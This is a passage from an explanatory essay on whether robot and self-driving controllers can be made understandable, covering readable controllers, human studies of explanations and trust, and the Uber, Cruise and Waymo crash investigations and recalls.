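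The network's small size did not seem to make it drive worse. A larger recurrent network predicted recorded steering best but drove poorly when the team disturbed its camera images. Zewe (2021), in *These neural networks know what they're doing*, reports that in simulated drone flights, small networks of this kind did as well as others on easy tasks and better on hard ones, such as chasing an object through heavy rain. When steering a car, they focused on the horizon and the edges of the road. Ramin Hasani, one of the designers, concluded that people can "know and point out" how these networks make decisions. But the focus on the road is the same kind of evidence as a saliency map, and good performance in rain doesn't make a network readable.

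### Decisions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes the perception stage more readable. The model first estimates properties that people have named, such as "microwave door open", and then chooses its action from those estimates alone. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this design for a robot arm that stores food, heats bread and makes drinks. A language model proposed the concepts and people reviewed them. A vision-language model then labelled each training image with the concepts present, and the team trained a small layer on top of a fixed image network to reproduce the labels. A decision tree uses the layer's output to choose the next skill, such as opening the microwave.

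The table shows how much of the correct skill sequence each method completed, on average, before its first wrong choice. All the methods also had information from the previous step.

| Task | General vision-language model | Linear formula with the same concepts | ConceptTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 43% | 100% | 95% |
| Heating bread | 68% | 80% | 85% |
| Preparing cola | 20% | 87% | 95% |
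| Brewing coffee | 5% | 18% | 37% |

This comparison is a weak test of whether readability reduces performance. The vision-language model chose skills based on a description of the task, whereas ConceptTree learned from labelled examples. Comparing ConceptTree with an opaque network trained on the same examples would be fairer.

The design did help with diagnosing mistakes. In one case, the bread was already in the microwave, but the robot chose to open the door instead of closing it. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. When the team changed that value to 1, the tree output the correct action. An engineer can therefore trace the error to perception rather than the decision rule. However, correcting one value by hand doesn't prevent the layer from making errors on later images.

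A concept's value can also contain information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem called leakage. Suppose a car's value for "pedestrian ahead" is usually 0.9 when the pedestrian is walking and 0.7 when the pedestrian is standing still. A tree that splits at 0.8 would be testing whether the pedestrian is moving, but an engineer who trusted the label would think it was testing whether a pedestrian is there.

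ConceptTree could allow leakage because its concepts can take any value between 0 and 1, and because Wen and colleagues trained the concept layer partly on how well its values predict the right skill. Performance fell moderately without this training. The training may have made the concepts more accurate, or it may have added information about the skill to their values. One way to check would be to round every value to 0 or 1 and see whether performance falls. Rounding would also have changed 0.555 to 1, the same correction the team made by hand.

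Even without leakage, the tree explains only which skill the robot chose. A separate low-level policy moves the arm, so the tree can't explain why the arm knocked over a cup while closing the door.

### Programs that replace the network

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence in *Pixel Code Policy* that precise, camera-based control does not need a neural network. They gave an AI coding agent 50 demonstrations of each task and had it write an ordinary program to control the robot. The program measures features of the image with older techniques such as colour thresholds and template matching, keeps track of which stage the task has reached, and calculates movements with formulas fitted to the demonstrations. It uses no neural network while the robot is working.

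On 15 real tasks, including inserting a small pin and folding clothes, the programs succeeded in 84.7% of trials, compared with 41.7% for π0.5, a VLA that the team trained further on the tasks. The gap was especially large for precise work (81% against 24%) and for tasks that required memory (91% against 34%). The team picked the best of three candidate programs for each task, which may have raised the programs' success rate a little but probably can't explain a gap this large.

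Results were closer in simulation, where the programs averaged 78.2% success across 50 tasks and π0.5 averaged 70.7%, but π0.5 did better on 18 of them. When placing a pair of shoes, for example, π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time and the program 32%. The programs also need varied demonstrations. For inserting the pin, success was 0% with one demonstration, 50% with ten and 95% with fifty. A program for tying a knot never succeeded until the agent received feedback on the program's failures, and then it succeeded 55% of the time.

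The programs for the simulated tasks have a median length of 320 lines, so a programmer could read one in an afternoon. The towel-folding program originally found the towel by its colour, which an engineer could discover from the code. Chavan and colleagues, by contrast, had to run many trials to discover that their robot arm relied on colour. After one demonstration with a lighter towel, the coding agent rewrote the code for finding the towel so that it separated the towel from the background. The program then also worked on a previously unseen green towel.

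Parts of these programs are still hard to interpret because they contain fitted coefficients that turn image measurements into movements. A coefficient for one coordinate of the wrist explains a movement no better than a neural network's weight does, but an engineer can see which measurements go into the formula. *DiPRL* (2026), which trains programs by reinforcement learning, notes that researchers still need to check whether such programs are easier to understand. It also warns that using a simple programming language, such as one without loops, may produce a readable program that performs worse than the best possible one.

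Programs have done well on other real robots too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of robot programs written by AI, describes a project in which finished programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks, without help from a person or an AI agent. In another project, however, an agent worked for 240 hours without producing a program that could plug in an Ethernet cable on its own. On simulated household tasks for humanoid robots, programs did worse than a VLA trained for those tasks.

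The survey also points out that a program is limited by the functions it can call. On legged robots, programs usually call learned controllers for walking. If such a robot falls on its way to a door, the program may show why it was going there, but the cause of the fall may be inside a neural network.

### Simple rules that overrule a network

A safety envelope leaves the network in control but limits what it can do. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary object at speed v. If its brakes take t seconds to respond and then slow it by a metres per second every second, its stopping distance is

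vt + v² / 2a

At 15 metres per second, with t = 0.2 and a = 6, the car needs about 22 metres to stop. A small program could pass on the network's commands while the gap is larger than this and brake otherwise. Whenever it overrides the network, people can read the exact reason in the log.

But the rule doesn't explain anything the network does within the limits, such as changing lanes or slowing down for no apparent reason. It also doesn't explain why the network was still driving towards the object at 22 metres. And the rule works only if the object is detected, so if a neural network supplies the distance and misses a pedestrian, the rule won't trigger the brakes.

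Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that checks the paths its learned model generates. The same model also supplies signals for these checks, so one perception error could affect both the path and the check. NVIDIA uses a similar design in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where an end-to-end system handles the core driving and a conventional safety system runs alongside it. These designs may well prevent crashes, but neither company claims that its checks explain the learned system's driving decisions.

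Goodall's objection that no set of rules can cover every situation is less of a problem for an envelope, which only has to specify what is forbidden. But sometimes every option is forbidden. In one of his examples, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past and probably still hit it. An envelope that forbids any path likely to end in a crash forbids all three, so the car needs another way to choose.

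### Whether readable controllers perform worse

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, she says, nobody would need the model. If it matches only 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and users can't tell which. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's predictions may rely on different information. For example, a model might predict rearrests from age and criminal record, while an explanation reproduces its predictions using race.

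Her argument about perfect explanations works well for networks A and B. When v and d aren't negative, A is a perfect and much simpler substitute for B, so an engineer who knew this could install A instead. But this helps only if someone can find a simple substitute, so the argument again depends on performance.

Rudin argues that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and readability. Her best evidence comes from data with meaningful categories. A model with three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, predicted rearrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped much more, because it let the team correct errors in the data.

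VIPER's results support Rudin's view for robots that work from a few meaningful measurements, since small trees matched the networks on three of its four tasks. But a camera image consists of thousands of pixel values that mean little individually, and critics can reply that no readable controller performs as well as a network on such images. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that readability is harder to define there, though she thinks designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. She had worked on applications in areas such as medicine, criminal justice and finance, not robotics.

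Jiang and colleagues' results show that the critics' reply is too strong as a general claim. Their programs work from camera images and did twice as well as a leading neural policy on real tasks. However, each program does one job at a fixed workstation, and two of them needed new code to work in a dark room with a moving light. No comparable result exists for driving in traffic. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that purely end-to-end systems can't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, since rivals such as Tesla and Wayve are building such systems. Waymo still relies on learned models to perceive the road, predict what others will do and plan a path.

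Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. Applied to robots, this rule might affect a factory arm with a single repetitive job, but probably not a self-driving taxi. A weaker rule she suggests would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how well readable methods do on the same task. This would not be much of a burden for an arm like the ones Jiang and colleagues tested, since their coding agent took 3.8 hours on average to generate a program, while training π0.5 for a task took 7.4 hours.

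## Studies of whether explanations help people

A program or a heat map explains a robot only if someone can use it to reach the right conclusion about the robot. Researchers have tested many kinds of explanation on people but have often measured whether people trust the robot more afterwards, which is one of the least informative measures.

### What raises trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies of many kinds of AI systems. People tended to trust a system more if it was more explainable, but the correlation was only moderate. For robots, *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites Hancock and co-authors' meta-analysis of 69 studies, in which the robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust. It also cites experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, explanation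 or promise fully restored people's trust after a robot had failed them three times.

Explanations can change what people think of a robot even when its performance stays the same. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine drives, each in three versions that differed only in the car's explanation. For example, when the car slowed for a pedestrian, it said it was braking for a pedestrian, braking for a cyclist, or merging right because of a cyclist.

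| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | Would let the car drive | Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.59 | 36.5% | 6.38 | 5.16 |
| Right action, wrong reason | 3.48 | 24.3% | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Wrong action, wrong reason | 2.71 | 16.0% | 2.20 | 2.84 |

Participants' confidence in the driving fell even though the car drove correctly every time, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues. The participants' reaction was reasonable, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make a worse mistake later. Seeing all three versions may also have made the errors more noticeable.

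The researchers wrote these explanations themselves, so an "accurate" one matched the scene but did not necessarily give the car's actual reason for braking. An explanation that named the pedestrian would presumably have been rated just as highly even if the car had braked for a shadow. The experiment therefore shows that people give lower ratings to explanations that contradict what they can see, but not that they can tell when an explanation misstates why the car acted.

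A vague explanation can also avoid contradicting the scene. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) took 39 people on three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the car called every bicycle, motorbike and car a "vehicle" and every traffic light a "traffic sign", which hid any mistakes in its perception. On the other two, it gave details, some of them wrong. None of the mistakes affected the driving.

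| Explanations | Felt safe (1–7) | Felt anxious (1–7) | Felt like taking over (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Detailed, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Detailed, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Passengers felt about as safe with vague explanations as with detailed ones that were nearly all correct, but they were clearly more anxious when half the explanations were wrong. A manufacturer could therefore keep passengers calm by making the explanations vague instead of improving the car's perception. These explanations weren't shown to be faithful either. They came from a separate program that predicts a car's actions, and the researchers edited them and added the errors.

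### Why trust is a poor measure of success

Trust ratings may partly measure whether people like the explanation. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people's trust in the robot and their satisfaction with its explanations had a correlation of 0.949, so the two questionnaires may have measured nearly the same thing.

People can also trust a false explanation as much as a true one. In an experiment with language models in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw one explanation at a time rated answers as equally trustworthy whether the explanations were faithful or unfaithful. The paper cites another study in which explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Omeiza and colleagues cite a similar finding, that placebo explanations can have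 the same positive effects on people as real ones.

A developer can get high trust scores with fluent, invented reasons. If a robot is faulty, a good explanation should make people trust the robot less, but a study that measured success by trust would count that explanation as a failure.

### Predicting what the robot will do

A more useful test is whether people can predict the robot's behaviour. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) split 150 people into five groups and showed them one video of a robot opening a medicine bottle and one of it failing to. One group saw only the videos. Three groups also saw a live display of the steps the robot was planning, the forces on its gripper, or both. The last group read a short summary at the end of each video. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot to open a bottle, and predicted its next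 actions in a new video without any explanation.

The table compares each group with the one that saw only the videos. The differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the paper's test statistics.

| Explanation | Trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Planned steps | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| Gripper forces | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Both displays | +0.63 | +0.85 |
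| Text summary | no clear difference | +0.55 |

The text summary helped people predict the robot's actions without making them trust it more. Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction as a second measure of trust, but the two are better treated separately, because someone who correctly predicts that a robot will fail to open the bottle has good reason not to trust it.

The live displays were more faithful than most explanations in this field, because they showed information that the robot's software was using at the time. But people's trust rose even when the display showed only the planned steps, which left out the touch information the robot also needed. The robot opened more bottles when it combined planning with touch, and on the bottle with the hardest lock, touch alone worked better than planning alone.

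In this experiment, people predicted the robot's actions on the same bottle they had already seen, so remembering the usual sequence would have helped. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses a harder test. People watch demonstrations of, for instance, how much a robot avoids mud, and then predict its path through a new environment. This test is closer to what a user needs to predict when asking what a care robot would do in an emergency.

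### Finding faults

People can miss a fault even when they have an exact description of what a robot may do. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people sets of rules for simulated robots playing capture the flag on a grid. For each set, people had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could follow them. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at which times, and people read them as formulas, indented English or decision trees. The rules were faithful by definition, since they determined which plans the robots could use.

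On average, people answered correctly 45% of the time. Half the rule sets were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. People tended to approve rules whether or not they were safe, so they did well on valid rules but were usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Both effects were large (0.82 and −1.12 standard deviations). People were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

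Neither English nor decision trees clearly improved people's answers. This weakens the claim that a controller is readable because it is a tree or a short list of rules. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers that described specifications like these as interpretable, and none reported testing this on anyone but their authors. However, most of the 62 participants had little or no background in formal logic, and those who knew more did somewhat better. A verifier could also do this kind of checking, leaving people to decide only whether the rules were the right ones.

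People are also bad at rejecting wrong advice when they can't check it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who were unsure of their own answer followed a consistently unhelpful AI assistant 61% of the time. That rate fell to 21%, about the level of chance, only when people were very confident beforehand and received feedback that the assistant kept getting things wrong. Relying on a machine more than its performance justifies is called overtrust. The experiments did not involve robots, but a remote operator who can't see what a robot's cameras capture may be in a similar position to the unsure participants, unlike Kaufman's passengers, who could see the road.

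### Helping a robot recover

Explanations have been more successful at helping people work out why a robot has stopped. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested 70 non-experts on a simulated robot moving objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Participants had to identify the cause of each failure and its solution, first for six failures without help, then for twelve more with one of four kinds of explanation or none.

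The simplest explanation was "Robot could not find the object." Another version added that the object was hidden from view, and the remaining two added the last step the robot had completed to each of these. People improved more at identifying the causes of failures when the explanation gave a reason than when it only named the failed action. The type of explanation (a reason, only the failed action, or none) accounted for about 17% of the variation in this improvement. The version with both a reason and the last completed step worked best overall.

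These explanations were true, because the researchers had created the failures and knew what caused them. But the explanations described the robot's circumstances, such as an object being out of reach, not why a neural network had chosen an action.

Das and colleagues then trained a network to write such explanations from the robot's internal data. They tested it on 41 people, using failures in an office instead of a kitchen. People who read the generated explanations identified causes much better than people who had none. They also seemed better at identifying solutions, but that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The researchers concluded that the generated explanations were as effective as the ones they had written by hand, but with only 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the two.

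The generated explanations could also be wrong. Ten trained versions of the network averaged about 82% accuracy, and the network sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to other objects. Someone who believed the wrong explanation might move the object closer when they needed to clear space around it.

Understanding a failure doesn't always allow people to fix it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) points out that a robot can explain a mistaken belief without giving the person any way to correct it. If a robot says it won't pour a drink because the cup is full, the user needs to be able to tell it that the cup is empty. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses explanations to prompt corrections. A real robot arm tells people what it hasn't properly learned, such as keeping a mug away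 from a laptop, and they then demonstrate the right movement. The researchers compare this with letting people watch the robot make the mistake.

### Relying on the robot only when it is right

A person supervising a robot needs to rely on it when it is right and intervene when it is wrong, which researchers call calibrated or appropriate reliance. Measuring this takes two numbers, one for each behavior, because serious problems can go unnoticed in a single number.

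Suppose a robot makes 100 decisions, 90 right and 10 wrong. The table shows what a supervisor might do with no explanation, with an explanation that is merely persuasive, and with one that helps reveal mistakes.

| Explanation | Accepts, of 90 right decisions | Intervenes, of 10 wrong decisions | Total accepted | Total handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 5 | 86 | 86 |
| Persuasive | 88 | 1 | 97 | 89 |
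| Informative | 84 | 8 | 86 | 92 |

The persuasive explanation makes the supervisor rely on the robot more, and because the robot is usually right, more cases are handled correctly. But the supervisor now misses nine of the robot's ten mistakes instead of five. The informative explanation leaves overall reliance unchanged, so a study that measured only reliance would find no effect. If each missed mistake could injure someone and each needless intervention only causes a short delay, the persuasive explanation is worse than no explanation.

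*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommended measuring behaviour, such as reliance or compliance, as well as trust. This is an improvement, but researchers also need to record whether the robot was right each time. Trust ratings can't replace these measurements. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found only a modest correlation between how much people trusted an automated system and how often they followed its advice. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (2020), Rosenthal and Carter gave people a second task while they supervised a robot, which revealed changes in trust that they didn't report in surveys.

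Studies that measure people's decisions are fairly encouraging. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, showing people the reasoning behind automated advice usually helps them accept good advice and reject bad advice. But some studies found no benefit, and in one case people became less accurate because they agreed with the system too readily. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and co-authors with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust based mainly on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on transparency led them to reject more of its mistakes. Two groups could therefore report similar levels of trust but differ in how well they guard against errors.

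### Two seconds or two months

An explanation is useless to a supervisor who has no time to take it in. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviewed studies of how long drivers take to regain control from an automated car. The average was 2.72 seconds, with individual studies averaging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds. Saying "braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" takes nearly three seconds at an ordinary pace, so a driver who listened to the whole sentence before reacting would take longer than average to regain control.

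An explanation method that doesn't help a person supervising a self-driving car may still be very useful for investigating a crash. A supervisor with two seconds to act can use a warning tone or a highlighted object, but can't check whether that object actually influenced the network's decision. A crash investigator may have two months to test several possible causes by rerunning the network, removing a pedestrian from the images, or replacing some of the network's activations with those from another run.

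Robots can give people more time by explaining problems earlier. LeMasurier and colleagues (2024) compared robots that explained failures afterwards with robots that predicted problems and explained them in advance. People found the advance explanations more timely and easier to understand, and had more trust in the robots that gave them. A robot can only explain a problem in advance if it predicts the problem, which it can't do if it has failed to detect a pedestrian.

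People can also learn about a system before they start using it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, instructions describing simple features of the algorithm substantially improved how well people and the system performed together. Showing a valid measure of confidence with each decision did not help. An hour spent learning that a robot often misses dark objects at night may help its supervisor more than constant explanations.

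### What the studies can't show about trained operators

Most of these experiments tested members of the public or students for less than an hour. Das and colleagues recruited people online, and the average age in Kaufman's study was under 24. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a systematic review of research on transparency in safety-critical work, included only 17 controlled experiments.

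Trained operators might use explanations better, since they know the machine and have practised for emergencies. They might also pay less attention after months without an incident. In the study by Siu and colleagues, people who knew formal methods judged the rules more accurately, but they were particularly prone to overestimating how often they were right. Trained operators may show the same pattern, so it is risky to assume that professional training will be enough to meet a legal duty of human oversight.

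The effects of explanations may also change with experience. Rosenthal and Carter found that an explanation affected people's trust in a mobile robot at first, but this effect faded over several trials. A single-session study can't show whether an operator would still read the explanations after a year.

The consequences are also much milder in a laboratory. Omeiza's passengers could not take control, and Kaufman's only said what they would prefer. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) had people solve puzzles with a robot that froze, planned badly or failed to grasp a piece, and the researchers chose failures that could not harm anyone. Ethics rules make this hard to avoid, but people may react differently when they are responsible for someone's safety.

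Real faults are also much rarer than those in experiments. If a robot makes a dangerous mistake in one in 1,000 decisions, only about 3% of sessions with 30 decisions would contain one. Researchers therefore add far more mistakes, as Siu and colleagues did by making half their rule sets invalid. Such experiments measure how well people find faults when faults are common, but an operator may have to notice the first one in months.

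## What crash investigations and recalls could explain

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself around Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch for rare mistakes. She was distracted by her phone when the car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash in unusual detail. Its account shows how much investigators can explain when a robot keeps readable logs, and which question they still could not answer.

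### Tempe, second by second

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the car's modular system. The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), labelled each one, predicted its path and planned around it. The car was travelling at about 45 mph in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing from the left.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
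|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
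| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The predicted path depended heavily on the label. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. It normally refined the prediction using the object's earlier positions, but it stopped using them whenever the label changed. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no earlier positions. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had only a tenth of a second of position history for her as a "bicycle" and predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane.

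Uber's designers had also not planned for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the software assigned such pedestrians no goal. It could still have predicted the woman's path from her speed if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, but it never labelled her as one.

The braking rules then used up most of the remaining time. Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. If the permitted braking could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard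 to make the collision less severe.

The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, with no signal to the operator. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late for a driver to regain control. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The rules are clear enough that anyone can estimate how they affected the impact speed. Judging by the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, and it needed nearly 27 metres to stop from 43 mph at 7 m/s². Braking at that rate immediately would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because the limit on how fast braking could build up meant the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later removed the delay and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With both changes, the impact speed would have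 been about 23 mph. These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes.

### Why the label kept changing

The NTSB's account of the path predictions and the braking is about as faithful as an explanation can be, because it is made up of logged values and the written rules that used them. But it doesn't explain why the software's label for the woman changed from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle". The closest it comes is explaining that the software never labelled her a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk, and the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

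This explains the software's predictions better than it explains the labels. In the same report, the NTSB notes that the software could predict a crossing path for someone away from a crosswalk as long as it kept labelling them a pedestrian, so it must have been able to apply that label there. A rule about crosswalks also wouldn't make the software switch between "vehicle" and "other" several times in about a second. Perhaps the classifier had learned from too few examples of people pushing bicycles, or the combined outline of the woman and bicycle changed as she walked. Investigators could have tested these ideas by editing the recorded sensor data and running the classifier again, but the NTSB describes no such experiment.

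The case also does not show that investigators tried and failed to explain a neural network. The *Vehicle Automation Report* does not specify what kind of program assigned the labels, and the investigators may not have tried to find out why it confused a woman with a vehicle. They did not need to know this for their main conclusions. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its final report, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors, and traced both to a poor safety culture. For example, Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. Investigators can recommend better supervision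 and a second braking system without explaining the classifier's mistake.

Uber's engineers also repaired much of the system without that knowledge. They changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, so that a wrong label would do less damage. They then ran the crash data through a version from September 2018. Uber reported that this version correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is encouraging, but the new version contained many changes, so the test doesn't show which one corrected the label. The test also covered only the crash scene, which the engineers had the most reason to get right.

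### Why the Cruise car moved again

Five years later, investigators of a crash in San Francisco traced one mistake further back. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped on top of her. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

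Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the causes, and published a redacted version of the review (Cruise, 2024). After a collision, the car could either make an emergency stop and stay put or pull over out of traffic. According to Cruise's recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, the choice depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Exponent found that the software had wrongly registered a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed still.

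The software registered a side impact because it had the pedestrian's position wrong. According to a passage from the review quoted by The Autopian, the car's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors just before impact, and only her raised leg was in view. A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept searching for a place to pull over.

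Exponent could therefore trace the mistake from the car's movement, through two intermediate outputs, to a blind spot in the sensors. Engineers can act on every step of that explanation by moving a sensor, correcting the map, or making the car stay still whenever it may have hit a person. Exponent also found that the software's intermittent recognition of the pedestrian just before the impact did not affect what the car did after the collision, because the software responded to every object other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian.

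The seconds before the collision are less well explained. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) gives a timeline based on the published documents. The Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was walking through its lane, because a learned model predicted, correctly, that she would be gone before it arrived. She then stopped in the next lane with the Nissan approaching. The software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked them only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path. Its tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent 2.0 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and it last recognised her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. While the car was dragging her, her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

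The failure to consider a collision between two other road users looks like a design choice, which people can understand without examining the inside of a network. The lapses in recognition are more like the changing labels in Tempe. The published review lists them but not their cause in the perception software. Whole pages of the review are blacked out, so the public can't tell whether the software was too opaque for Exponent to explain the lapses or Cruise kept the explanation private.

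Exponent and Koopman also drew different conclusions from the same figures. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had started braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in its lane. Koopman concludes that the car could have stopped in time. If it had reacted only when she landed, it would have had to brake with no delay. But the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the second impact, so a car that responded to the first collision would have had about two seconds to start braking. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the second collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had responded to the first, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure. It also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her.

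Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, and Uber's system had reported none in Tempe. Both cars did what their programs specified in situations that their designers had handled badly, so looking only for broken parts would not have explained the cars' behavior.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out while children get on or off. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around such a bus. According to NHTSA, the car first stopped, then passed in front of the bus near children who were getting off.

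Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December and explained why in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars have features that stop them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. These features had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes registered that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path.

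This explanation is good but incomplete. It identifies the release that introduced the behaviour, the intermediate output that was wrong and the priority that turned the wrong output into a violation. Waymo wrote that the software "reasoned that it should proceed", but the account doesn't depend on the software having reasoned in any human sense. The explanation doesn't cover why the new prediction method produced the wrong output when the old one had not. Waymo fixed the problem without needing to answer that, by changing the priorities so that staying still for a school bus came before keeping out of another vehicle's way. It finished installing the update on 17 November 2025.

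A fix like this can work only if the car recognises the bus and its signals. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

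To someone on the pavement, this would have looked just like the behaviour Waymo had described in its recall, where a car stops and then drives on too early. But here a person gave the wrong answer. An explanation that was right for the incidents of autumn 2025 could therefore be wrong for this one, and a company that assumed a single cause would repair the wrong thing. The NTSB has not yet explained why the software needed to ask, or why the agent got it wrong. It later added a 25 March incident to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

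NHTSA had meanwhile sent Waymo a long list of questions, published as *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). NHTSA asked for a brief explanation of the decision-making behind each collision or possible violation, with video showing the car's planned path alongside the paths it had predicted for other road users. If the car's behaviour was still "not fully interpretable", Waymo had to add views of whatever else in perception or planning had influenced the decision. These are in effect a modular system's intermediate outputs, which are useful for finding the stage that went wrong. NHTSA did not ask for tests of whether those outputs had caused the behaviour.

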